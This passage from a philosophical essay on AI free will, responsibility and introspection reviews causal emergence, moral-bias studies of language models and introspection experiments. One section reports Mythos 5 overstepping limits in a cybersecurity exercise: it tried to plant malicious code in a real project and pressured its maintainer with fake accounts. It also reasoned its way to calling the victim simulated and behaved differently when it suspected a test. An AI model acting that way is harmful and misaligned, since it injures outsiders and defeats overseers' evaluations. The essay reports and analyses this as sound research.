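| How often we set states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Micro-level | Macro-level |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

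Hoel compares the micro-level in the top row with the macro-level in the bottom row. He acknowledges that the choice of a macro-level model can "warp" the distribution of interventions, and that the result can never exceed the channel capacity of the micro-level. He answers the complaint that the experimenter imposes these weights by saying that nature may also push a system into some states more often than others. If so, we should use nature's weights at both levels, and the two scores in our example will again be equal.

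In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges that other researchers have criticised the equal weights. He further replies that each level should treat its own states equally, because otherwise, to judge how strongly a switch controls a bulb, we would have to consider how many atoms each contains. He also argues that causal emergence doesn't depend on his original measure. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) examined more than a dozen measures from different fields, and all of them showed causal emergence in a simple model whose transitions were highly uncertain.

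Hoel's main reply is a new measure that no longer gives a system a higher score for having more states. One version divides effective information by the maximum possible for a system with that number of states. With the weights in the bottom row of the table, the micro-level has 1 bit out of a possible 2, or 0.5, and the macro-level has 1 out of 1, so the macro-level still scores higher when the weights match. But the new measure gives the light switch and the 256-position dial the same score, and in 2016 Hoel used that pair to argue that the number of states matters. He says that researchers can put the number of states back in when they want to pick a single level for a model. The new score seems to show that the macro-level description is more efficient, with no wasted distinctions. That is a good reason to use the description in explanations, but it doesn't show that the macro-level adds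 an influence that the micro-level lacks.

The gain also vanishes if every micro-state has exactly one successor and one predecessor. Hoel leaves open whether physics is like that. He argues that if it is, this would hold only for a model of the entire universe, with nobody outside it to intervene.

The looping system from List's argument has this property. On Hoel's original measure, its micro-level scores 2 bits and its macro-level, with states A, B and C, scores only 0.918 bits. So the uncertainty that gives the system alternatives on List's account makes its macro-level causes weaker on Hoel's. The two ideas are compatible only if the uncertainty and the reliability come at different stages. For example, both votes are open to the committee member before she makes up her mind, but her arm goes up reliably once she intends to vote yes.

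List's case for control doesn't depend on Hoel's numbers. Hoel gives a simpler argument, using a thermostat that reads 20°C. The room's temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of its particles wasn't, because countless other arrangements would have produced the same reading. The same reasoning favours an intention over the exact state of someone's neurons, and it doesn't require any choice of weights.

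### Consciousness and self-making

List argues that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) take the opposite view in *Only what exists can cause*, based on integrated information theory. According to this theory, consciousness is a physical system's existence for itself and not just for an observer. They argue that only things that exist in this way truly exist, and that only what truly exists can cause anything. An unconscious robot's intention would therefore cause nothing, even if it explained the robot's movements well.

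Integrated information is, roughly, what a whole system specifies about its own past and future beyond what its parts specify separately. Suppose two relays each copy the other's last state, and all their states are equally likely. Together, their present states carry 2 bits about their next states, but each relay alone carries 0 bits about its own next state, so all 2 bits belong to the whole. If each relay copied itself instead, the whole would still carry 2 bits, but each part would carry 1, so the whole would add nothing. The measure used in integrated information theory is more complicated than this subtraction, but it also depends on how the physical parts affect one another. Supporters of the theory generally think that ordinary computers have too little integration of the right kind, whatever software they run.

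It follows that two robots could run the same program, pursue the same goals and respond identically to every change we made, yet only one might have free will, because their circuits are wired differently. This is consistent, but we couldn't use any of List's tests to tell which robot was free. We would first have to accept the theory, including its claim about what truly exists, which is far more controversial than anything in List's three conditions.

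Farnsworth's *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* (2017), quoted by List, argues that the main obstacle to free will for present-day robots is "their lack of being a Kantian whole". A Kantian whole is something whose parts exist by means of one another and for the sake of the whole. A bacterium makes its own membrane, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals that make more membrane. A delivery robot's wheels, by contrast, come from a factory, and a technician replaces them when they wear out.

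This difference is real and may help explain why a bacterium has something at stake and a robot doesn't, but it is less clear that free will requires it. A patient on a ventilator and a dialysis machine relies on equipment and other people to stay alive, yet she can still decide to refuse treatment. Farnsworth could answer that she remains a largely self-making organism whose goals grew out of keeping herself alive, whereas a robot's goals come from its designers. That makes the objection partly about where the robot's goals came from, and the woman raised to be honest also got her goals from outside herself.

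### From free will to responsibility

The philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela goes further than List, who leaves open whether any current system has free will. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that Martela's 2025 study found that generative AI meets all three conditions. The study examined two agents built on language models: Voyager, which plays the game Minecraft, and a fictional military drone called Spitenik. Martela says they have "functional" free will, as opposed to "physical" free will.

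List broadly agrees with Martela's approach but objects to the label "functional free will" because it may sound like a lesser version of real free will. In his view, free will exists only at the level of agents, not at the physical level. This is consistent with the rest of his account, but anyone unconvinced by his argument about alternatives has a reason to keep Martela's label. It lets us say that an agent chooses between options and controls what it does, while leaving open whether it could have done otherwise in the sense that concerns opponents of compatibilism.

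The label matters because people tend to draw moral conclusions from the phrase "free will". Neuroscience News, for example, says in its summary of Martela's study that autonomy may shift moral accountability from developers to AI agents. List's argument doesn't support that step, because he regards free will as necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. He treats free will as a descriptive notion, about whether we can explain something as a choice-making agent, and responsibility as a normative one. Great apes plausibly have free will in his sense, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought, so we don't hold them morally responsible. A delivery robot might likewise have several routes open to it and take the stairs because of its own plan, without being able to consider that the patient upstairs is in pain.

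## Responding to moral reasons

If the patient upstairs is in pain, the delivery robot has a reason to hurry, even if it can't consider that reason. Philosophers call this a normative reason, meaning one that favours an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes it from a motivating reason, which is one for which somebody acts. A nurse who runs upstairs because her shift is about to end does what the patient's pain favours, but the pain isn't why she runs. An agent that responds to moral reasons has to act because of them.

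### Receptivity, reactivity and ownership

The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, hold that people are responsible for actions over which they have "guidance control". The action must come from the agent's own reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism here is whatever process leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or, in a less fortunate case, a seizure. Their account has three parts:

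- Receptivity: the mechanism recognises reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand.
- Reactivity: the mechanism turns the reasons it recognises into choices and actions.
- Ownership: the mechanism is the agent's own.

A nurse who saw a fever of 39° as a reason to call a doctor, but not a fever of 40°, would not recognize reasons in an understandable pattern. Fischer and Ravizza require much less for reactivity, only that in some possible situation the same mechanism would lead the agent to act on a good reason to do otherwise. They think that a mechanism able to react to one such reason could react to any. So a smoker who knows he should stop but doesn't can still be responsible for smoking. His responsibility doesn't require List's alternative possibilities, because it depends on how the mechanism that actually operates would respond to other reasons.

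*Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) discusses a review in which Alfred Mele objects that this definition of reactivity is too weak. Mele imagines a man so afraid of going outdoors that he would miss his daughter's wedding next door, although he would leave if his house caught fire. The man reacts to one reason, but it would be harsh to blame him for missing the wedding. The objection seems right to me, though the example doesn't show how much reactivity would be enough.

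Dennett also ties freedom to responding to reasons. He thinks there can be reasons for what a bacterium does even though nothing in the bacterium represents them, and he uses the intentional stance to identify them. Moral agents are special because they can also state their reasons, discuss them and change their minds. Dennett treats this as a competence of the whole agent that comes in degrees, whereas Fischer and Ravizza examine the particular mechanism behind an action. He also does not separately require the agent to have made the mechanism its own.

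### Equal information, different reasons

Suppose a hospital asks three programs whether a robot should deliver a bottle. Half the bottles contain medicine and half contain poison. Each prompt includes the bottle's contents and lists the options "deliver" and "withhold" in random order. The first program delivers medicine and withholds poison. The second always picks the option listed first. The third picks the first option if the bottle contains medicine and the second if it contains poison.

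| Program | Information that the whole prompt gives about the answer | Added by the contents, once we know the order | Added by the order, once we know the contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by the contents | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Goes by the order | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Mixes the two | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The total is the same for all three, so it can't show which program responds to the reason. The third program is a useful warning, because it does use the fact about poison but reverses its verdict when someone reorders the options. If A is the answer, R the relevant features and N the irrelevant ones, a better test has two parts:

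I(A; R | N) should be high

I(A; N | R) should be 0

Answers should vary with what matters (R) and stay fixed when only other things (N) change. The test works only if R and N vary independently. If all the bottles of poison and no others had red labels, a program that read only the labels would do as well as one that checked the contents.

As with the thermostat whose wires were crossed, reversing every answer leaves the scores unchanged, so someone has to specify which answers are right and which features are relevant. Nearly everyone agrees that the order of the options is irrelevant. But moral philosophers disagree about whether it matters that the passenger in Porter's dilemma is your mother, and calculating bits can't settle that disagreement.

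### Saying no to both questions

One way to run the test is to ask about the same two outcomes twice, changing only which outcome happens if nobody acts. Cheung, Maier and Lieder did this with both models and people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). The models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, than people did. Cheung and colleagues tentatively traced it to the fine-tuning that turns a general model into a chatbot. Lee, Song and colleagues point out in *OMIT the Action* (2026) that the comparison used only 13 pairs of stories and few kinds of model. They built a set of 218 pairs.

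In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend will kill the deer to end its suffering if the driver asks. In the second, the friend is about to kill it unless the driver objects. A model that favors ending the deer's suffering should answer "yes" to asking the friend and "no" to stopping him. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer suffering in the first version and leads to its death in the second.

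Such a model may look perfectly stable because it gives the same word each time. If the two versions are equally likely, the version carries 0 bits of information about the word but 1 bit about what happens to the deer, so the outcome the model chooses depends entirely on the framing.

Lee and colleagues tested eight models. In three families, the larger model answered "no" to both versions less often than the smaller one:

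| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27.4% | 16.5% |

This suggests that the bias shrinks as models improve, though all these models are far behind the best current ones. The rates would also be lower for a random set of dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected stories on which simulated followers of different ethical theories disagreed. The eight models showed the bias in about 30% of those stories and about 12% of the stories left out. A model with a low rate can also have the opposite bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "no" twice in only 6.3% of pairs, but it answered "yes" twice in 22.7%.

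Asking a model to state a moral principle before answering reduced the bias on average, but asking it to give a tentative answer and then argue against it made the bias worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already chosen inaction may use its later reasoning to justify the choice.

Calling the pattern a bias assumes that the difference between acting and not acting is irrelevant here. Many people think it is worse to kill than to let die, and someone who holds this view could decline both to order the deer's death and to interfere with a friend who has decided on it. That position is at least coherent, but a similar one would be harder to defend in another of the pairs, where a man owes money to a relative and has either not yet arranged the repayment or already scheduled the transfer. If he should repay the debt, it hardly matters whether the transfer is already scheduled.

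### Bad smells and moral verdicts

Irrelevant details affect people too. In some experiments, pleasant smells made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) gave language models moral questions, each preceded by a short story about, say, a picnic or a foul smell. When one option was clearly right, unpleasant stories lowered a small Llama model's probability of choosing it by about 30 percentage points on average. Unpleasant stories also raised a small Gemma model's probability of judging other people's behaviour "wrong" by about 48 points.

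Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, reached a more positive conclusion using some of the same distracting stories. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without added stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. A model that gave the same list for every case would also be stable. To rule this out, Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with people, which they take to show that models find the right features in cases without such additions.

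The two results are compatible. Kilov and colleagues tested newer models, while three of the four that Shaw and colleagues tested with stories had only 3 or 4 billion weights. The studies also measured different things. Listing the relevant features requires something like receptivity, but reaching a verdict also requires the model to use those features. After reading about a smell, a model could therefore still notice that a hit-and-run victim needs help but become less likely to choose helping.

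Neither experiment shows that a model has a settled moral outlook. In a recent proposal for testing moral competence, summarised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Haas and colleagues warn that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. Fischer and Ravizza require an understandable pattern, in which the answers fit together across many cases. A model might pass each stability test separately while reasoning like a utilitarian in one and a strict rule-follower in the next.

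### Knowing and doing in the AISI replays

All these studies examine what models say. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether models could break into a practice computer network. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, went outside the exercise. It tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

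Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools so that nothing could reach the real internet. They edited the summary the model used to track its work, adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the attack. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer in most cases that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16. The clarifications therefore carried a good deal of information about how the model answered questions, but practically none about whether it would continue the attack.

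This looks like receptivity without reactivity, as with the smoker who knows he should stop. Yet when Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. That is probably enough reactivity by Fischer and Ravizza's definition, which requires only one effective reason. But an instruction stopped the model where the prospect of harming someone had not. Like Mele's frightened man, it could react to one kind of reason and not to the kind that mattered, though it doesn't seem to have had anything like the phobia that makes his case sympathetic.

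The gap may have other explanations. The process that answers a direct question may differ from the one that guides a long task, even though both use the same weights. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training meant to make the model behave well may carry over less effectively to long, difficult tasks. If so, the answers show that one mechanism is receptive to moral reasons, but a different mechanism, which may not have been, produced the attack. A question about harm also draws the model's attention to harm. Among the models that attacked, the share of attacking runs with any explicit reasoning about harm ranged from 11% to 57%.

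Mythos 5 may also have persuaded itself that the reason didn't apply. It often concluded, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was a simulated character. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers include. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. When they repeated the question after each step of the task, Mythos 5 gave this answer increasingly often as the task went on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", and think the motive was probably to finish the task. We don't usually excuse an embezzler who similarly persuades himself that he is only borrowing the money.

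The model may also have noticed that it was in a replay. The maintainer in the replays was simulated, so a model that realised this could have carried on without harming anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from their main comparison because it suspected a simulation so often, but they don't think this problem undermines their findings about Mythos 5. Noticing a replay also can't excuse the original incident, in which the maintainer was real.

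I find motivated reasoning the most convincing explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour, because the change in its answers during the task is hard to explain otherwise. It would mean that receptivity failed too, at least while the model was working. But most of the evidence is what the model wrote, which may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

Six of the seven models compared often attacked after clarifications that led them, when asked, to say that attacking would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behavior in just three models.

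They also ran 100 simulated scenarios to see how often models would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for the newer Opus 5.5. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, though Astra usually stated that its tool results were fake. In a separate study of its own incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its models over time, which it suspects is due to changes in training.

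Even the improvement in Anthropic's models is hard to interpret, because the newer ones were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their values. A driver who slows down only for speed cameras is responding to a reason, but the reason isn't the safety of pedestrians. To tell whether the models were responding to moral reasons or to signs of a test, researchers would need scenarios that the models couldn't recognise as tests.

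### Whether trained values can be a system's own

A future model might pass every such test even if its responses came from a mechanism that wasn't its own. *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza’s View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness* describes ownership as one of two factors that work together in guidance control, so responsiveness can't make up for a lack of ownership. If a surgeon secretly put a chip in a man's brain that made excellent moral decisions for him, the decisions would respond to reasons, but we would hesitate to credit him with them.

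According to Fischer and Ravizza, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. As children, they learn from experience that their choices affect the world, and they come to accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices. Keshet denies that language models endorse what they write and thinks they can't do anything comparable, such as recognising a broken promise as a failure of their own. A model can write "that was my mistake" and correct its answer. But training can produce that sentence whether or not the model has any view of itself, so the apology is weak evidence that it does.

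The origin of a model's values raises an older difficulty for compatibilism. In a well-known version of the manipulation argument, the philosopher Derk Pereboom describes four cases in which a man called Plum commits murder for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his community strictly trained him to be selfish, and in the fourth he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Each time, Plum acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons. Most people would excuse him in the first case. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next is important enough to make him responsible, so we should excuse him in the fourth too.

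A language model's history is closest to the second and third cases. A company shapes the model's values before anyone uses it, and keeps adjusting them until satisfied with the results. Nobody trained Mythos 5 to attack a programmer. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured whatever reasoning allowed the model to complete its tasks. But as with the robot's accidental urge to collect keys, a value isn't the model's own just because nobody planned it.

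The usual reply is that parents also give children values before the children can agree to them. If values from outside could never become our own, hardly anyone would have values of their own. This seems right, but the reply works best for people who can later examine what their parents taught them. A woman raised to be honest may come to think that she should lie to protect a friend from a violent husband, and reaching that conclusion will change her slightly. Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that present AI systems mostly have autonomy only over how they pursue their goals, while agents in nature also change their ultimate goals. A model can discuss the friend's case intelligently, but the discussion does not change its weights. If its developer later trains it on the discussion, the developer decides which lessons it keeps.

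Dennett offers another way to distinguish upbringing from manipulation. He argued in *Elbow Room* (1984) that our past doesn't control us, because a controller needs feedback about what it controls. Engineers can't steer a space probe once it is out of range, even though they launched it. Parents likewise lose control as their children grow up, but Pereboom's first neuroscientists never lose it. An AI company is somewhere between these two cases. It can watch what its model does and retrain it, and there are good reasons to want it to do so after an incident like the one in July 2026. An employer can watch an employee just as closely without making her values any less her own, but can't rewrite them overnight.

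Some compatibilists reject Pereboom's first step and hold that Plum is responsible even if neuroscientists designed him, provided that he really responds to reasons. On their view, training wouldn't excuse a model either. But Mythos 5 might still have an excuse if the process that produced the attack never registered that the target was a real person.

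## Self-models and knowledge of one's own states

Even if Mythos 5 did register that its target was a real person, it would also have had to recognise the attack as its own. Blame seems to require some self-knowledge, but people use that word for several different abilities. The hospital's delivery robot might do any of the following:

- read its log and find that it took the stairs yesterday
- predict that it will take the stairs tomorrow if the lift is busy
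- represent one of its own internal states, such as doubt about whether it picked up the right bottle
- use that representation to control what it does, for example by going back to check the bottle

Any visitor can read the robot's log, and one who has watched the robot for a month may predict its route as well as it can. The robot's doubt is harder to detect because it may not show. A self-model is an internal representation of a system's own states or behaviour that the system uses, so the robot doesn't have one if it registers its doubt but never acts on it or reports it.

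### What a responsible agent has to know about itself

In *Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness*, Farina (2022) builds on Sebastián's (2021) view that people doubt AI systems can be responsible because the systems may lack first-person representations. These are the kind of thought a person expresses with the word "I".

Suppose someone posts a notice on the hospital's network that robot 7 is carrying poison. Robot 7 could believe the notice, classify delivering poison as wrong, foresee the patient's death and even warn the nurses without realising that it is robot 7. It would then continue to the ward, and we could hardly blame it as we would blame someone who knew. Learning more about where each robot is wouldn't help unless that led it to think "I am carrying poison".

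An engineer could add a rule that stops the robot's wheels whenever a notice mentions its number. This would protect the patient, but philosophers disagree about whether linking the number to the wheels in this way could amount to a first-person thought. Some think first-person thoughts depend on conscious experience, and others try to explain them without it. Farina adds that if these thoughts presuppose awareness of a self, we can't decide whether AI systems could be responsible without first working out what a self is.

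Moral agents need the other kinds of self-knowledge for particular purposes. A nurse who promises to be back at six needs some idea of whether she will keep her word. A driver who notices that she is drowsy should pull over, and we blame her if she drives on. Her knowledge doesn't have to be private, since a dashboard camera could also alert her. Blame depends on whether the information reaches her, whether she takes it to be about herself, and whether she can act on it.

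Private knowledge matters more when we want to rely on what a system tells us. A model's testimony would be valuable if the model could report a hidden plan or an unmet desire that nobody else could easily detect, but we don't need it if the model can only repeat what we could have worked out from its output.

### A test for privileged access

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds because they can know their thoughts and feelings in a way that nobody else can. We can write a test for this using conditional mutual information. Let S be an internal state, R the system's report about it, and O the evidence available to an outside observer. The report has something to add only if

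I(R; S | O) > 0

Suppose a language model's sampling temperature is equally likely to be high or low, and the model writes either an odd sentence or a plain one. It writes an odd sentence 90% of the time at the high setting and 10% of the time at the low setting. The model then rereads its sentence and reports "high" if it is odd and "low" if it is plain. This report carries 0.531 bits of information about the temperature. But anyone else who has read the sentence can work out what the report will be, so it gives them no further information about the temperature.

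Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, discuss a real case in which a model writes a sentence about elephants and then judges its own sampling temperature. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause it. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose a researcher takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he reads it and says that he has a fever, his report is accurate and the fever helped to cause it, so it meets the definition even though he learned of the fever from the thermometer and not by introspection.

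Song and Lederman's team set four models from OpenAI and Google to temperatures from 0 to 2 and asked them for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual temperature. In a second study, the models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and none of them beat chance. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) takes this to show that the reports relied on surface cues that anyone could use.

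The score depends on what we include in O. An engineer with the prompt, the weights and the random seed could run a copy of the model and find out everything, including what the original was about to report. If O included all three, any report the model could make would score 0. Song and Lederman's team therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any that an outsider could carry out with the same amount of computation or less.

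A positive score doesn't show that the report is true. If a man says on the telephone that he is sober but slurs his words, the listener learns something about him that she couldn't have known without the call. Similarly, a garbled reply may reveal that a model's temperature is very high, even if it describes the temperature as low.

It also doesn't show that the system uses the information. A car's oil warning light alerts the driver to a problem she can't see, but the engine will run until it seizes unless she stops the car. To find out whether a robot uses its doubt about a bottle, we would have to change only the doubt and see whether the robot still goes back to check.

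### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could predict their own behaviour better than other models could. For example, they gave a model the start of a sentence and asked what the second character of its continuation would be, then had it continue the sentence in a separate conversation and checked. At first, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new tasks.

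| Model whose behaviour they predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to answer more like a different model, without telling it how its self-predictions should change. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

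These models are now old, and their self-knowledge was narrow. They couldn't usefully predict what they would name the main character in a story. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama itself at predicting whether Llama would change an answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" (76.5% versus 74.5%).

The experiment also shows that a model's use of "I" is weak evidence that it is describing itself. The training questions asked GPT-4o what "you" would say, even when the correct answer described Llama. GPT-4o could therefore learn to answer in the first person about a different system.

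Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off its second letter, "u". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that this would be privileged access, but treats "second-order computation", roughly computation about the model's own processing, as a separate condition. The distinction is sensible, since a woman can find out whether she would laugh at a joke by listening to it, without knowing anything about her sense of humour.

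Another difficulty is that Llama and GPT-4o may be bad at predicting each other simply because they differ in many ways. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made the comparison stricter by including nearly identical models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences and also asked it which was better.

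If a model could access its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match a near-twin's. The researchers found no such advantage. The models' answers were usually right but agreed only weakly with their own probabilities. These models weren't specially trained to predict themselves, so the result doesn't refute Binder and colleagues. It does suggest that the fairest comparison for a model is a near-twin, and a near-twin of GPT-4o given the same extra training might also have predicted GPT-4o's changed behaviour.

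*Can LLMs Introspect?* describes a later experiment that is more relevant to morality because it concerned how models weigh considerations. Researchers asked two models how heavily they had weighted each attribute of the options they chose between. The correlations between the reported weights and those that drove the choices were 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match. Training on accurate self-reports raised these figures to 0.74 and 0.75 in new domains. It also raised the correlations for weights that nobody had trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. A model with this ability might tell us how much it favours its "mother" in Porter's dilemma. But the experiment measured lasting tendencies, and a model could know its tendencies without knowing what produced a particular verdict.

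### Detecting an inserted thought

Researchers can test whether a model's report depends on its current internal state by changing that state. Lindsey (2026) did this with several Anthropic models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, while it prepared to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern for "bread". Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

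To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identify the word correctly. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. If researchers injected a thought in half the trials, a model that reported one in 20% of those trials and in none of the others would provide 0.108 bits of information about whether a thought had been injected. That is about a fifth of the thermostat's figure, but the prompt doesn't reveal whether there was an injection, so an observer who sees only the prompt has 0 bits.

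Lindsey found that the patterns did not make the model more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, the injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but the model seemed to know what the thought was in only 2 of 50 answers.

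Lindsey says that a model is introspectively aware only if its report comes from an internal representation of its state, and not just from a tendency to say a word. The experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this condition. A model that says "yes" before naming the thought has done more than produce the word "bread", but it may only have a fairly simple way to detect that something is out of place. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which uses the same task, tries to exclude some misleading successes. Under its grading rules, a model fails if it says that it detects bread, because this could mean a loaf rather than a thought.

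Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to what Sebastián and Farina have in mind. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said it had not. But when Lindsey also inserted the pattern for bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. So the model judged whether an action was its own partly by its earlier internal state, not just by the transcript. The experiment also shows that researchers can give a model a false memory of an intention.

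### A workspace that models can report

Techniques for looking inside models have since improved. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic searched for internal patterns that, on average over many texts, make a model more likely to produce a particular word later. They call the set of states that combine a few of these patterns the "J-space", after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.

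In one experiment, researchers asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for soccer was active just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced it with the pattern for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representation of each item into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for 6–7% of the representation's variation, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength. The model's reports about what it is thinking therefore depend mostly on a small part of its internal activity.

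This is good evidence that the reports depend on internal states, but the reports can still mislead. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for Spanish with the one for French. The model said the language was French when asked to name it, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do so. Its report described the altered pattern but not the process that was producing the text. If something similar happens without tampering, a model could sincerely deny having a bias that shapes its behaviour, as people sometimes do.

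Much of the J-space has little to do with self-knowledge. When a model is asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the pattern for "spider" appears before the answer, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. The model is using a representation of a spider, not of itself. Some examples look more like self-monitoring. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model told not to think about something often thinks about it anyway, and patterns for "damn" and "failure" then frequently appear.

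A training experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives better evidence about control. They taught a model what ethical principles to state if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" began to appear in its J-space, and removing them largely reversed the improvement. So the representations a model would use to explain itself can also guide what it does. It is less clear that they represent the model, since "honest" might describe the kind of person it is trying to be or just the kind of answer the situation calls for.

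The name "workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness that says information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has any experience. Supporters of integrated information theory would look for the answer in the hardware instead.

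### Changing one's mind after a choice

People sometimes adjust their opinions to fit what they have done. If someone who dislikes a policy agrees to write an essay in its favour, she often ends up liking the policy more, especially if she thinks she chose to write the essay. Psychologists usually explain this by saying that she sees herself as someone whose actions and opinions should agree.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, looked for the same effect in GPT-4o. In each of the first study's 150 trials, the model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or on an unrelated subject, and then rated Putin as a leader. The researchers told it to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge, but its ratings still moved strongly toward the view it had written.

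A second study, with 900 trials, compared two kinds of instruction. In half the trials, the researchers told GPT-4o which essay to write. In the rest, they said it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. The table shows how many standard deviations the average rating was from the average after an unrelated essay.

| Essay | No choice | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
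| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

Most of the change occurred without any choice, which is unusual in people. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may be a "context window effect", in which favourable text makes more favourable text likely. But they argue that such an effect shouldn't depend on choice. They also had another model rate the essays, and found that differences in quality and tone didn't explain the extra shift that came with choice. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self, though they don't claim that it is sentient.

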